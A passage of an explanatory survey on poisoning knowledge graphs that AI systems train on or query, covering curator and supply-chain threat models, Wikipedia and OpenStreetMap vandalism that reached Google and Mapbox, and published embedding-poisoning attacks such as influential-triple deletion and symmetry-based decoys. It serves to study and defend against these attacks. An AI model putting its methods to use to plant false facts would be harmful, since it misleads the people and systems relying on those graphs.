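# Poisoning of knowledge graphs through curator access and ontology merging

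## What is a knowledge graph, and who can change what it says?

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as short statements, each linking one thing to another, such as a drug to its manufacturer, a gene to its function in the cell, or a city to its country. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, trace the phrase back to at least 1972 and its modern use to 2012, when Google announced the Google Knowledge Graph. Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and others followed with their own. Some graphs are open, which means anyone can read them online. Volunteers build these graphs, or programs extract them from Wikipedia. Other graphs belong to companies, which use them internally for search, recommendations or risk assessment.

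AI systems learn from these graphs and look things up in them, so a false statement in a graph can lead a system to give a false answer. Poisoning means deliberately planting false content to make a system that relies on the data go wrong. An attacker can do this most directly by being a curator or taking over a curator's account. A curator here is any person or program with the right to add, change or approve content. A less direct way is to corrupt another dataset that the graph's owners will later copy in.

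### A pharmacy catalogue

Take an invented pharmacy whose catalogue has five lines:

- Zelvat is a Supplement.
- Zelvat is made by Norvane.
- Zelvat has batch number B17.
- Every Supplement is a Product.
- Every Medicine is a Product.

The three lines about Zelvat are triples. A triple is a statement made of a subject (Zelvat), a relation (is made by) and an object (Norvane). In RDF, the main web standard for such data, an asserted triple is a claim that the relationship holds, and a graph is all of its claims joined by "and" (W3C, *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, 2026). Strictly speaking, one false triple therefore makes the whole graph false, even if the other million are true.

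The last two lines are axioms, or rules. An ontology consists of the graph's classes (Supplement, Medicine, Product), its relations (is made by, has batch number), and the axioms that connect them. Given "Zelvat is a Supplement" and "every Supplement is a Product", software can derive that Zelvat is a Product. This is called an inferred fact because nobody entered it. The derivation relies on entailment. One graph entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Entailment guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true, but the software also derives conclusions from false premises.

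Now suppose somebody adds "Zelvat is a Medicine". None of the five lines rules this out, since a thing can belong to two classes at once. Software could detect a contradiction only if the catalogue also had an axiom that no Supplement is a Medicine. Software also can't treat the new line as false just because nothing else in the graph supports it. Hogan and colleagues explain that OWL, the most widely adopted ontology language, assumes an open world, in which a statement missing from the graph may still be true. Even where a real contradiction exists, W3C does not require software to detect it.

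The pharmacy also buys from a wholesaler, whose own catalogue has a class called Food Supplement and an item numbered W-302. Merging the two catalogues into one usually takes two kinds of statement. A mapping is a statement that a term in one ontology corresponds to a term in another, here that Supplement corresponds to Food Supplement. An identity link is a statement that two identifiers refer to the same thing, here that W-302 is Zelvat. Without the identity link, the merged catalogue would list two separate products, and whatever the wholesaler recorded about W-302, such as a storage temperature, would not become a fact about Zelvat.

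Mappings vary in strength, and people often don't record which strength they mean. Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, recommend a vocabulary that runs from logical equivalence through exact, close, broad and narrow matches to "related in some unspecified way". "Red Delicious" maps to "Apple" only as a broad match, because there are other apples. In their experience, most mappings circulate as ad hoc tables, often just two columns of matching terms, that don't show how strong each match is or whether an expert reviewed it. They warn that inaccurate mappings between disease terms could lead to wrong diagnoses when health records move between systems.

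Provenance is the record of who or what stated a fact, when, and on what source. For "Zelvat is made by Norvane", it might name the wholesaler's price list, the date of import and the curator who approved it. Graphs vary a lot in how finely they record provenance. *Knowledge Graph Re-engineering Along the Ontological Continuum (extended version)* (2026) compares ten graphs, including Google Data Commons, which attaches the original provider's web address to every triple, and Bio2RDF, a life-science graph that keeps one provenance record per dataset. If a source turns out to be bad, an owner with provenance on every triple can remove exactly the triples that came from it, while an owner with one record per dataset may have to choose between discarding the dataset and checking it by hand.

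### Three ways an AI system uses the graph

The oldest of the three is to train a model on it. The model learns an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each entity and relation. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) describes the usual training procedure. A scoring function φ takes a head entity h, a relation r and a tail entity t, and returns a number φ(h, r, t) that indicates how likely the triple is to be true. Training raises the scores of triples in the graph and lowers the scores of made-up ones, which the software creates by swapping the head or tail of a real triple for another entity, as long as the result is not already in the graph. For example, (Zelvat, is made by, Norvane) is a positive example and (Zelvat, is made by, B17) might serve as a negative one. After training, the model can score triples that nobody has entered and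 so predict missing facts.

This procedure judges whether a triple is true only by whether it is in the graph. A planted triple therefore enters training as a positive example, and a true triple that someone has deleted can become a negative one. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (Cortes, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) points out that embeddings stay tied to the version of the graph that produced them and lose the provenance of the underlying data. If the pharmacy fixes a false triple, existing embeddings still carry it until someone retrains the model, and nobody can tell from the embeddings where it came from.

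A second use leaves the model alone and puts facts in front of it at the moment of answering. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, write the version that draws on a graph as two steps. A retriever takes the question q and the graph G and selects a small relevant part:

G_q = Retriever(q; G)

The language model f then receives the question and the selected part in a single prompt, and produces the answer:

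a = f(Prompt[q, G_q])

For the question "Who makes Zelvat?", the retriever should select the Norvane triple and leave out the batch number. Some retrievers pick triples whose embeddings resemble the question. Others have a language model propose a chain of relations and then look for chains in the graph that match it. Either way, for a false triple to change the answer, the retriever must select it and the language model must rely on it over what the model learned in training.

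In the third arrangement, an agent queries the graph itself, with no separate retriever to select records. An agent is a language model that decides for itself when to call tools, such as a graph query, and acts on the results. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied agents of this kind on a 42-million-node graph of computer code. The agents reach the graph through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and get back exactly the records that match their query. The records are not ranked by similarity, so there is no such ranking for an attacker to manipulate or a defender to monitor.

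These uses also differ in how soon a false triple takes effect. It affects an embedding only at the next training run, whereas a retriever or an agent working on the live graph can pick it up within seconds. A few newer systems don't fit neatly into any of the three uses. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions rBio, a biology model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative whose developers used the Gene Ontology to reward outputs that agree with established facts. Such a checker could reward the model for repeating a false entry.

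### From source to answer

A fact usually passes through five stages on its way to an answer: entry, review, merge, release and use. Different people and programs have write access at each stage.

Entry is the busiest stage, and both people and programs do it. At the pharmacy, a staff curator might type in the Norvane triple from a data sheet, or an import program might load it overnight along with ten thousand others. The Gene Ontology, a shared resource describing what genes do, shows the same mixture at a larger scale. In July 2025 it held over 1.1 million experimentally supported statements about genes. Annotation groups in a consortium enter these from published papers, and computational pipelines add more statements based on indirect evidence. Aleksander and colleagues break down the roughly 108,000 statements about RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. About 13,000 are manual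 entries with direct experimental support, and another 5,000 are manually reviewed on other evidence. Programs inferred the remaining 90,000, so software produces most of the statements in at least this part of the resource. Open graphs such as Wikidata also let volunteers enter statements.

Fewer people can write axioms than facts, and changes to axioms go through a separate process. *Representation of non-coding RNA-mediated regulation of gene expression using the Gene Ontology* describes a revision in which the curators changed facts with one tool and ontology terms with another, and tracked the two kinds of change in separate public repositories. According to *A Change Language for Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a domain expert or curator usually requests a change in ordinary language, often as a ticket on the project's page, and a specialised ontology editor turns the request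 into edits. Someone without the right to edit might therefore still get a false axiom added by submitting a convincing ticket.

Agents have also begun to write to knowledge graphs, sometimes by design. The Gene Ontology team has deployed one to help research and create terms, with a validation tool checking its changes, and was still evaluating the workflow when Aleksander and colleagues wrote. Elsewhere, loose configuration lets agents write. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, agent tools connected to the database through one shared session that did not enforce separate rights for each user, so any logged-in session could issue commands that changed the graph. They describe this setup as common, so an agent that its owners think only reads the graph may well be able to change it.

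At review, a person or software checks the new content. *LingShu* (2026), a graph that connects traditional Chinese medicine with modern biomedicine, has a fairly careful review process. Trained curators claim tasks by type of entity, inspect each extracted term beside its source text, and flag doubtful records. Software then checks that every submission fits the ontology before it goes into the graph. The software check would reject "Zelvat is made by B17", because B17 is a batch number, but it would accept a triple naming the wrong company, because that triple has the right form. Only the human inspection could stop such a triple, and only if the reviewer compares it with a source the attacker has not also altered.

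When a graph merges in other sources, it takes in statements from people its owners may never have heard of. Cortes and colleagues reviewed sixteen biomedical graphs and counted the sources each ingests. Monarch, which links genes to diseases and symptoms across species, had 87; RTX-KG2 had 63, ROBOKOP 50 and SPOKE 47. Some of those sources are themselves collections of other databases, and most of the graphs do not record which ones. The Gene Ontology uses at least eleven outside ontologies, including ones for chemicals and anatomy, and ROBOKOP ingests Gene Ontology statements. A curator at the start of such a chain can therefore affect the contents of graphs they have no access to.

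Release fixes a version for others to use. The Gene Ontology tracks all changes at every release and archives old releases, but of the sixteen graphs in the review, nine had clearly identified stable versions and only seven had a public place to file requests. Fifteen named a person or organisation to contact, so a user who spots a false triple can usually write to somebody, but other users may never see the complaint. At the final stage, use, the system answers from whichever version its operators have installed.

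### Who the attackers are

An insider is an attacker who uses editing rights that were legitimately granted. What an insider can change depends on their role. For example, a pharmacy's product curator can change who makes Zelvat, though perhaps not the rule about Supplements. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues define insiders more broadly as any authenticated users who can write to the database, and their attacker can create, alter and delete data at will. An insider's main advantage is knowledge gained from working on the graph, such as its naming habits, which fields reviewers skim, and when a colleague is likely to approve edits without checking them.

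Zhao and colleagues model a weaker attacker, who can read the whole graph but can only add triples, a few per question, using entities and relations the graph already contains. The attacker cannot see the retriever, the language model, the prompts or the correct answer to the question under attack. Zhao and colleagues chose these limits because many real graphs require extra permissions for deletion and because new entities attract attention. An insider would probably face fewer restrictions, so results under this model are better read as what a modest attacker can do than as an upper limit.

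A compromised curator is a legitimate one whose account or credentials somebody else controls. The attacker has the same writing rights as the real curator but at first lacks the curator's knowledge, and has to work out the graph's conventions by reading it. The provenance record will name an innocent person, which helps hide the attacker's identity. An attacker may not need to steal a password. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues note that on cloud systems a program running on a curator's machine may inherit login tokens stored there, and that an outsider can also talk an authenticated user into running a prepared query, which needs no stolen account.

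An attacker who compromises an upstream source, such as the wholesaler's catalogue or a public database, or the import program itself, can alter the target graph without accessing it directly. This attacker can write anything the import will accept, but may not know who imports the source, which mappings they apply or when the next import will run. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studies a similar problem in text, the poisoning of public security knowledge that AI security agents consult. It treats the supply chain for that knowledge as a realistic target, citing earlier work in which attackers with small budgets got their own content into widely used collections. This makes the same route plausible for graphs, but it is not evidence about graphs, where content must also get through mappings and format checks.

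Attackers' goals vary more than their ways of getting in. Some want one false answer. A rival of Norvane's, for example, might care only about who appears to make Zelvat. Zhao and colleagues count this kind of attack as successful when the set of answers leaves out the correct one. In research on embeddings, the equivalent aim is to raise or lower the score of one chosen triple. Other attackers want false answers to a whole class of questions, such as which products a shop may sell without a pharmacist. A false axiom suits that purpose better than many false triples. Still others want to make the graph so unreliable that people stop using it. This takes the least knowledge but many more changes to the graph, and it is presumably the easiest to notice.

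### Errors and planted instructions

A false triple looks the same whether it was planted or entered by mistake. "Zelvat is a Medicine" could come from a saboteur, a tired curator, or a program that misread a leaflet. Zhao and colleagues consider honest errors hard to avoid even in graphs with no outside editors, because software extracts facts imperfectly and confuses entities with similar names. The Gene Ontology took part in a trial in which language models wrote term definitions, and some of the definitions were plausible but contained subtle errors that only the more expert curators noticed.

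A false triple has the same effect on the system that reads the graph whether it is a mistake or an attack, but the difference matters a great deal when estimating risk. Mistakes occur more or less at random, and most affect facts that nobody asks about. An attacker picks a triple that matters and designs it to get past review. A system that copes well with one random error in a hundred triples may therefore still fail against a single chosen one. Mistakes do show whether a false statement can get from a graph to a user at all.

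Poisoning also differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. If the description field for Zelvat contained an instruction to recommend Norvane's products, that would be prompt injection. The triple "Zelvat is a Medicine" contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for commands will not catch it. As Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues put it, the agent receives "false facts, not false instructions", and then reasons correctly from them. An attacker who can edit a graph's text fields can plant instructions there as easily as false facts.

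## Have false edits reached systems that people use?

In 2018 and again in 2026, a false statement added to a Wikipedia article appeared in Google's Knowledge Panel, the box of facts shown with search results. Software fills the panel from Google's Knowledge Graph, and no employee approves each entry. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so neither editor needed stolen credentials or a position of trust. Both edits look like pranks or ordinary vandalism, and there is no sign that either editor was targeting Google.

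### Sam Altman's date of death

At 09:47 UTC on 12 August 2026, an editor rewrote the opening of the English Wikipedia article on Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to claim that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day. The editor also put the whole page into the past tense. A volunteer undid the change at 10:29. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* takes this sequence of events from the page's revision history. The claim stood for 41 minutes by tbreak's count, or 42 according to Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2026) in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life*, a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper.

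According to the onyxdigital blog post *The correction runs on a different clock* (2026), the editor also changed the article's infobox, the column of labelled fields beside the article, such as "Born" and "Occupation". A program can read a labelled field much more easily than a paragraph, so a false death date there is already close to the false triple (Sam Altman, died on, 12 August 2026).

Google's software picked up the false death date. Somebody posted a screenshot of Google's panel showing a "died" field at 12:36 UTC, two hours after the Wikipedia article was corrected. A second account didn't put the death date back until 12:39, so Google can't have got it from that edit.

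Nobody outside Google knows exactly when the panel stopped showing the false date. *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) reproduces a post on X in which the company said the date was "no longer appearing". X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, and this post's ID gives 16:06 UTC. If the screenshot was taken just before it was posted, Google kept showing the false date for at least two hours and at most about five and a half after the edit was gone from Wikipedia. That fits Complex's *No, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Isn't Dead*, which reports that Google showed the date "for a few hours".

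Google said in its post that the change was not manual, and that vandalism of public information sources can affect what Search shows. It did not name Wikipedia. CzechCrunch's *Sam Altman je mrtvý, byl zavražděn, hlásal Google* points out that the timing alone doesn't prove where the date came from, since the panels combine hundreds of websites and licensed databases. That is true, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. The panel showed the same date as the edit, and McNeal notes that no major outlet had reported a death, so there were few other places the date could have come from.

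How the false date of death reached Google's panel is less certain than where it came from. Google could have read the Wikipedia article or another dataset that had copied it. The Wikipedia edit had put the whole biography into the past tense, yet the panel in the screenshot still described Altman as the current "CEO of OpenAI". Google must have taken the description and the date of death at different times or from different places.

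A reader notices at once that a dead man can't be the current head of a company, but software needs a rule to detect the contradiction, as the pharmacy's software did. Either Google had no such rule for its panels or its software didn't apply the rule here, perhaps because the description was a line of text rather than a triple.

Wikipedia's own defences worked roughly as designed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, said that volunteers had reversed the day's bad edits within 1 to 43 minutes, and that they deal with most vandalism within ten. According to onyxdigital, an automatic tool had also flagged the assassination claim as a possibly unsourced statement about a living person. But a flagged edit is already public when a human reviews it, so anyone who copies the page before then copies the edit unreviewed.

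The vandalism continued for much of the day. Later edits called Altman a "dropout" and changed his surname. The article was edited 22 times that day, compared with five times in the previous twelve days. Administrators then restricted editing to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits. This would stop casual vandals, but not someone willing to wait four days and make ten edits elsewhere first.

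Some reports described a second case on 13 August involving another AI executive. The blogger at onyxdigital read six months of the edit history of his Wikipedia article and found no false report of his death. The claim seems to come from one outlet's headline that grouped the two men together. The case doesn't belong in a count of false edits that spread, because no Wikipedia edit explains whatever Google showed about him.

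### "Nazism" in California

On 31 May 2018, Google's panel for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" among the party's ideologies. Vice News captured the panel and asked Google about it. Fortune (2018) reported that the ideologies disappeared from the panel the same day.

Sources disagree about when the Wikipedia edit was made and how long it lasted. NDTV, citing the change log, reported that an anonymous user added the word on 24 May, that another editor removed it a week later, and that a similar edit on the Thursday afternoon lasted one minute. Search Engine Land's *Google’s reliance on Wikipedia makes it vulnerable to search pranks* (2018) gives the same history and credits the Associated Press. Poynter (2018) instead dates the vandalism to 31 May, says it lasted less than a minute, and supposes that Google's software happened to read the page at that moment.

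The longer version is more believable because it doesn't depend on a coincidence and can explain Poynter's one-minute edit as a later repeat. Quartz also found in the revision history that the word had stayed up for several days, long enough for Google to store it and show it for up to a week. The week is an upper estimate, because no one recorded when the panel first showed the word.

"Nazism" stayed for days in the Wikipedia article on the California Republican Party, possibly because readers couldn't see it. Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018) quotes a Wikimedia Foundation statement that Google's panel drew on a vandalised version of the article, but that the vandalism "was not visible to Wikipedia readers in the text of the article". The Foundation didn't explain further. A vandal could produce this effect by changing where a link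 points while leaving its wording alone. The page would then look normal to a reader, while a program that follows the link would record the wrong ideology.

If that is what happened, this case is more worrying than the Altman one, though its subject was less dramatic. Volunteers catch false edits to Wikipedia mainly by reading its pages, and this edit would not have shown on the page. An attacker who understands how a downstream program parses a source can put false data in the parts that only programs use.

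Google removed the whole ideology field from the Republicans' panel instead of correcting it, while Quartz found the field still in place for the California Democrats. Removing a field is quick and safe, but it also removes true facts, such as "Conservatism" in this case, along with the false one.

Google gave nearly the same explanation for both incidents. In 2018 it regretted that "vandalism on Wikipedia briefly appeared on our search results" and said that no one at the company had made the change by hand. In 2026 it again denied a manual change, but referred to public sources without naming any.

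### One bad label in many products

Both Google cases involved one company copying the data, but in a third case, from August 2018, many products depended on the same copy. A vandal changed the name of New York City to an antisemitic one in OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that volunteers edit. OpenStreetMap isn't a knowledge graph in the strict sense, but it stores each place as structured data, with labelled fields for its name, type and so on, and the vandal's edit went directly into one of those fields.

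OpenStreetMap's volunteers soon restored the correct name, but about three weeks later, on 30 August, the false one appeared on maps in Snapchat, the bicycle-hire service Citi Bike and the property site StreetEasy. All three got their maps from Mapbox, which builds them partly from OpenStreetMap. Mapbox said its software had flagged the change for review, but a human reviewer had let it through by mistake.

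Mapbox corrected its map the same day, and its customers received the correction automatically because they drew their maps from the company's servers. If each customer had stored its own copy, each copy would have needed a separate repair. The shared servers had also allowed one reviewer's mistake to put the name into several unrelated products.

Mapbox also had a person review suspicious changes before release, a check that Google's panel apparently lacked. The review still failed to stop a very conspicuous false edit. A reviewer with a long queue of flagged changes may well approve a subtle one.

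### How long the copies stay wrong

These cases suggest that fixing an error quickly at the source does not protect everyone who uses its data. Wikipedia repaired the Altman article in about 42 minutes, but Google's panel seems to have stayed wrong for hours. OpenStreetMap also repaired its entry quickly, but Mapbox published the false name weeks later.

In an older case, by contrast, the false information stayed in the source for months and in copies for only a few weeks more. In 2005, a false Wikipedia biography linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. It stood from May to September, and onyxdigital notes that copies on Answers.com and Reference.com stayed up for another three weeks. The false information was only in article text, and those sites had copied whole pages.

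How long a false statement stays in a copy after the source is corrected depends on how the copier updates its data. A program that copied a page at 10:00 keeps what it found until it next reads that page. If the copier then holds new data for review, as Mapbox did, the delay grows. A copier that only adds new statements, and never removes ones that have vanished from the source, will keep the false statement indefinitely. Corrections on Wikipedia are usually deletions, which such a copier would miss.

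In all three cases from 2018 and 2026, the operator of the system that had copied the false edit acted after people complained, which may be why the copies were corrected as quickly as they were. In 2018 Google changed the panel after a journalist asked about it, and in 2026 it said it was responding to a flag. We can't tell from either episode how long the software would have taken by itself, though in the Altman case it had not corrected the panel in the two hours before the screenshot.

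Wikipedia publishes the time and account name of every edit, while Google publishes no comparable record for its knowledge panels. Outsiders have to date Google's errors from screenshots and complaints, so they can't tell how long a panel was wrong before the first screenshot or complaint.

False edits are more likely to come to light when many readers can recognize them. Thousands of people search for Sam Altman, and many would immediately know that the panel was wrong. The same is true of a political party with "Nazism" under its name or a map with a slur across New York. Very few readers would notice a false manufacturer listed for an obscure medicine. The famous cases are probably useful evidence of how false edits spread, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

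Not every false panel begins with a false edit. Google's panel also listed the rapper Eminem as dead on a December 10, according to PhoneArena's *Last weekend Google spread the date that Eminem died*. Google said that the Knowledge Graph uses a variety of sources, including Wikipedia, and that it has systems meant to detect such problems. The origin of the error is unknown, so the case can't be counted as a false edit.

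### Editors with something to lose

Some people have built up standing on Wikipedia, or the appearance of it, and used it to serve someone else's interests. They are a better model for an insider than a vandal with a new account.

In September 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users connected with an unofficial group of editors in mainland China and removed the special rights of about a dozen others, citing concerns about infiltration and the safety of other volunteers. Some of these people were administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors. In December 2022, the Foundation banned 16 users for conflict-of-interest editing in the Middle East and North Africa, saying they had close connections with outside parties. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on a network of 26 false accounts.

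The two rounds of bans show that established editors can come under suspicion of serving outside interests, and that the Foundation may respond only after years of accumulated behaviour. The bans are weaker evidence about knowledge graphs, because the Foundation acted on the editors' conduct and connections and did not publish a list of false statements. Without such a list, we cannot trace specific errors into other systems, as we can with Altman's date of death, or tell whether a correction reached any copies.

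Covert editing of this kind also differs from vandalism. An editor who wants to improve a client's reputation may remove a true but unflattering paragraph or give a friendly source more room. Much of that never becomes a triple. A change of tone would not reach a graph that takes only dates, names and categories from Wikipedia, but it would reach a language model that processes the whole article.

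Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project for structured data, is a more direct target than Wikipedia for anyone who wants to change a knowledge graph. Vandalism there is common enough that researchers have built automatic detectors. But the reports on both Google incidents describe edits to Wikipedia articles and don't trace either falsehood through Wikidata.

### From one false value to a false rule

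Every traced falsehood changed a source's information about a single subject: a man's date of death, a party's ideology, a city's name, a journalist's biography. The outsiders could only fill in fields that somebody else had defined. They could not change the definition of a person in Google's graph, or what follows from being dead, and no one altered an axiom, a mapping or an identity link. No insider at Google, Mapbox or Wikipedia planted these falsehoods, and nobody took over a trusted curator's account to do it.

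The evidence for effects on AI models is also thin. tbreak, citing a reconstruction by Search Engine Watch, attributes the Altman error to the older Knowledge Graph and not to Google's AI-written answers. The blogger at onyxdigital looked for a language model that had repeated the false death after Wikipedia's correction, but did not establish that any had. A different hoax reached AI answers in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's answer tool displayed the false claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The tool had combined a Reddit hoax, a fabricated local news site and a real report of a rabies death in Ohio. These sources were all web text, and no edited graph was involved.

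The lack of a documented insider case is only mildly reassuring. People caught these edits because they were absurd. If a curator quietly moved a class of products under the wrong heading, users would see nothing absurd enough to post online.

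## How do a few false facts mislead a model trained on the graph?

Google's panel repeated a false date of death that somebody had typed into Wikipedia. A model trained on a knowledge graph can also predict a false fact that nobody entered, because a few other edits have changed the numbers it calculates with. Researchers have attacked embedding models this way since at least 2019. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2025 that most research on poisoned knowledge graphs concerns embeddings, before turning to systems that look facts up directly. All of the experiments used the researchers' own copies of public data, so none of them had to get a false fact past a reviewer or into a working system.

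### How one false triple moves a product

TransE, a model from 2013, is one of the simplest embedding models, and most of the attack papers test it. It gives each entity a point in space and each relation a vector, which works like an arrow. Training adjusts them so that, for each triple in the graph, the subject plus the relation lands near the object. The score is the negative of the remaining distance:

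φ(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

Suppose the pharmacy's model has only two dimensions. Zelvat is at (0, 0), the relation "made by" is the vector (1, 0), and Norvane is at (1, 0), so Zelvat plus "made by" equals Norvane. Another firm, which has never made Zelvat, is at (0, 1), 1.41 from that sum. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that training uses no negative examples, moves only Zelvat, and minimizes the sum of squared distances.

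A curator now enters a false triple that lists the other firm as Zelvat's maker. The true triple fits best with Zelvat at (0, 0) and the false one with Zelvat at (−1, 1), so training puts Zelvat halfway between, at (−0.5, 0.5). The landing point is 0.71 from both firms, so the model scores them equally as Zelvat's maker.

Entering the false triple again would change nothing, because a graph holds each triple only once. But the curator can make the same claim with a relation that means nearly the same thing, such as "manufactured by", which has the same vector in the model. Two of the three triples now pull Zelvat towards (−1, 1), so it moves two thirds of the way there.

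| Triples about Zelvat's maker | Position of Zelvat | Distance to Norvane | Distance to the false maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| One true, one false | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One true, two false | (−0.67, 0.67) | 0.94 | 0.47 |

The model now ranks the false maker above Norvane, although the true triple is still in the graph.

The result depends on how much else the graph records about Zelvat. If nine true triples all fitted best with Zelvat at (0, 0), one false triple would move it only to (−0.1, 0.1). Norvane would then be 0.14 away and the false maker 1.27. In this simplified model, the false maker is closer than Norvane only when the false triples outnumber the true ones. That is much easier to achieve for a product with one or two recorded facts than for a famous one.

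Real training also moves the embeddings of the firms and relations, and the experiments used 50 to 300 dimensions, but false triples pull on them in the same way.

People mostly use such models to predict facts that are missing from a graph, and researchers measure attacks by the damage to those predictions. They hold back some true triples, hide one entity in each, and have the model rank every entity in the graph as a candidate for the hidden one. Hits@10 is the share of cases in which the right entity ranks in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of one divided by the right entity's rank, so a model that always ranks it first scores 1 and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. In most of the experiments, the attacker tries to push a true fact down the ranking, and any wrong entity that moves above the right one helps. Making the model rank one chosen falsehood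 first, as in the Zelvat example, is a narrower goal.

### Direct and indirect edits

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, automated the search for harmful edits. Their attacker has the graph and the embeddings a model learns from the clean version, and may add or delete a fixed number of triples for each target fact. The method first calculates which direction to move one of the target's entities to lower the target's score fastest. It then rates every possible edit. An added triple rates highly if it would fit well with the entity in its new position and badly in its old one. A deletion rates highly if the triple is holding the entity where it is. The attacker makes the edits with the highest ratings. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, this took less than 15 seconds per target.

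The targets were 100 held-back facts in each of two standard datasets. FB15K is part of Freebase, a large collaborative graph of general facts, and WN18 is part of WordNet, a graph of English words. In WN18, deleting one well-chosen triple per target cut TransE's Hits@10 from 0.70 to 0.26, while deleting a random one gave 0.71. Adding triples had less effect, with six per target lowering Hits@10 to 0.53.

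As the Zelvat arithmetic would suggest, the attack was weaker on FB15K, where entities have more facts each. Four deletions per target cut Hits@10 from 0.49 to 0.37. Eight additions cut it to 0.42, but random additions alone cut it to 0.46.

Anyone who checks the facts about Zelvat will find these direct edits. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried indirect edits, which change facts about a neighbouring entity, so a reviewer reading Zelvat's own entry would see nothing wrong. For example, the attacker might alter several facts about a wholesaler that stocks Zelvat. Training would then shift the wholesaler's position in the model, and Zelvat's position would shift too because the two are linked.

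The shift was small, because an entity's other facts limit how far it moves. With 20 added triples per target in WN18, Hits@10 fell only from 0.70 to 0.67, and with 60 in FB15K it fell from 0.49 to 0.47. Zhang and colleagues call this option stealthier and argue that the effort of checking grows exponentially with the distance between the edit and the target. But they tested edits only one step away, and even those had little effect. An attack that needs 60 false triples to shift one prediction slightly is also less stealthy than they suggest.

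### Finding the fact that matters most

Deleting one triple can do so much damage because some predictions depend on very few facts. An attacker could find the crucial ones by deleting each triple in turn and retraining, but that would take far too long. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) estimates each triple's influence without retraining, using existing techniques for explaining a model's predictions. The simplest compares the numbers the model computes for a training triple with those for the target, assuming that the most similar triples contributed most to the prediction. It worked about as well as methods that need much more computation on three of the four models tested.

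The attacker knows the model completely, including its learned embeddings, and may make one edit per target, close to the target in the graph. The targets were 100 facts that the model ranked first, so the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) began at 1.00. On WN18RR, a version of WN18 without its inverse relations, deleting the most influential triple for each target cut MRR to 0.56 for TransE, 0.25 for DistMult and 0.17 for the neural network ConvE.

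Additions were again much weaker. The attacker creates the added triple by replacing one entity in the most influential triple with a very dissimilar entity. On WN18RR, this lowered MRR by 11 to 14% for three of the models, but for TransE it did no better than a random nearby edit.

On FB15k-237, the corresponding version of FB15K, adding the attack's triples lowered MRR by 29 to 42%, but adding random triples lowered it by 27 to 39%. A hundred random triples among 272,000 are very unlikely to have done that much harm. Retraining itself is a more likely cause, because every target started in first place and any change in rank could only push it down. The choice of triples seems to have contributed two to five percentage points.

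### Raising a decoy

The same team made additions more effective by using the added triples to strengthen a rival to a true fact, called a decoy, instead of weakening the true fact's support. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fraud-detection graph whose model correctly predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe, a mobster. The attacker adds facts that connect Karl to the harmless Bob, which raises Bob and lowers Joe in the ranking of Karl's likely associates.

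The attacker never enters the decoy itself, only facts from which the model will infer it. Embedding models pick up regular patterns among relations, and the paper uses three of them:

- Symmetry: if one person is married to another, the second is married to the first. To promote the false maker, the attacker would enter the reversed triple, which states that the firm is made by Zelvat.
- Inversion: "owns" is the reverse of "is owned by". The attacker would enter that the false maker makes Zelvat.
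- Composition: two relations in a row imply a third, as when someone born in a city was also born in the country where the city lies. The attacker would enter that Zelvat comes from a certain plant and that the plant belongs to the false maker.

The attacker again knows the whole model, but can only add triples and gets one decoy for each of the target's two entities. Exploiting symmetry worked best. It cut DistMult's MRR from 0.90 to 0.57 on WN18RR and from 0.61 to 0.46 on FB15k-237. Random edits near the target only lowered the WN18RR figure to 0.86. DistMult is especially vulnerable because it scores a triple by multiplying together the lists of numbers that represent its two entities and its relation. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so a triple and its reverse get the same score.

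The composition attack backfired on TransE, raising its mean reciprocal rank on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.53. The added triples probably introduced a pattern that improved all the model's predictions, including those for the targets.

Two features of the experiment make symmetry look more dangerous than it would be in a curated graph. First, the researchers attacked all their targets at once. For DistMult on WN18RR, that meant 1,315 targets with two additions each, or about 2,600 false triples, 3% of the training data. Second, the experiment didn't check whether the added triples made sense, and a reversed triple usually doesn't. The pharmacy's software would reject "Norvane is made by Zelvat" for the same reason it would reject a batch number as a maker.

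An inverse triple would pass the check, since "the false maker makes Zelvat" has the right form. Such triples did little harm on these two datasets, whose creators had removed inverse relations. On the older WN18, which still has inverse relations, inversion was the most effective attack against a model called ComplEx. Many working graphs store both directions of a relation, so the results on the cleaned datasets probably understate this risk.

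### A false answer to a whole class of questions

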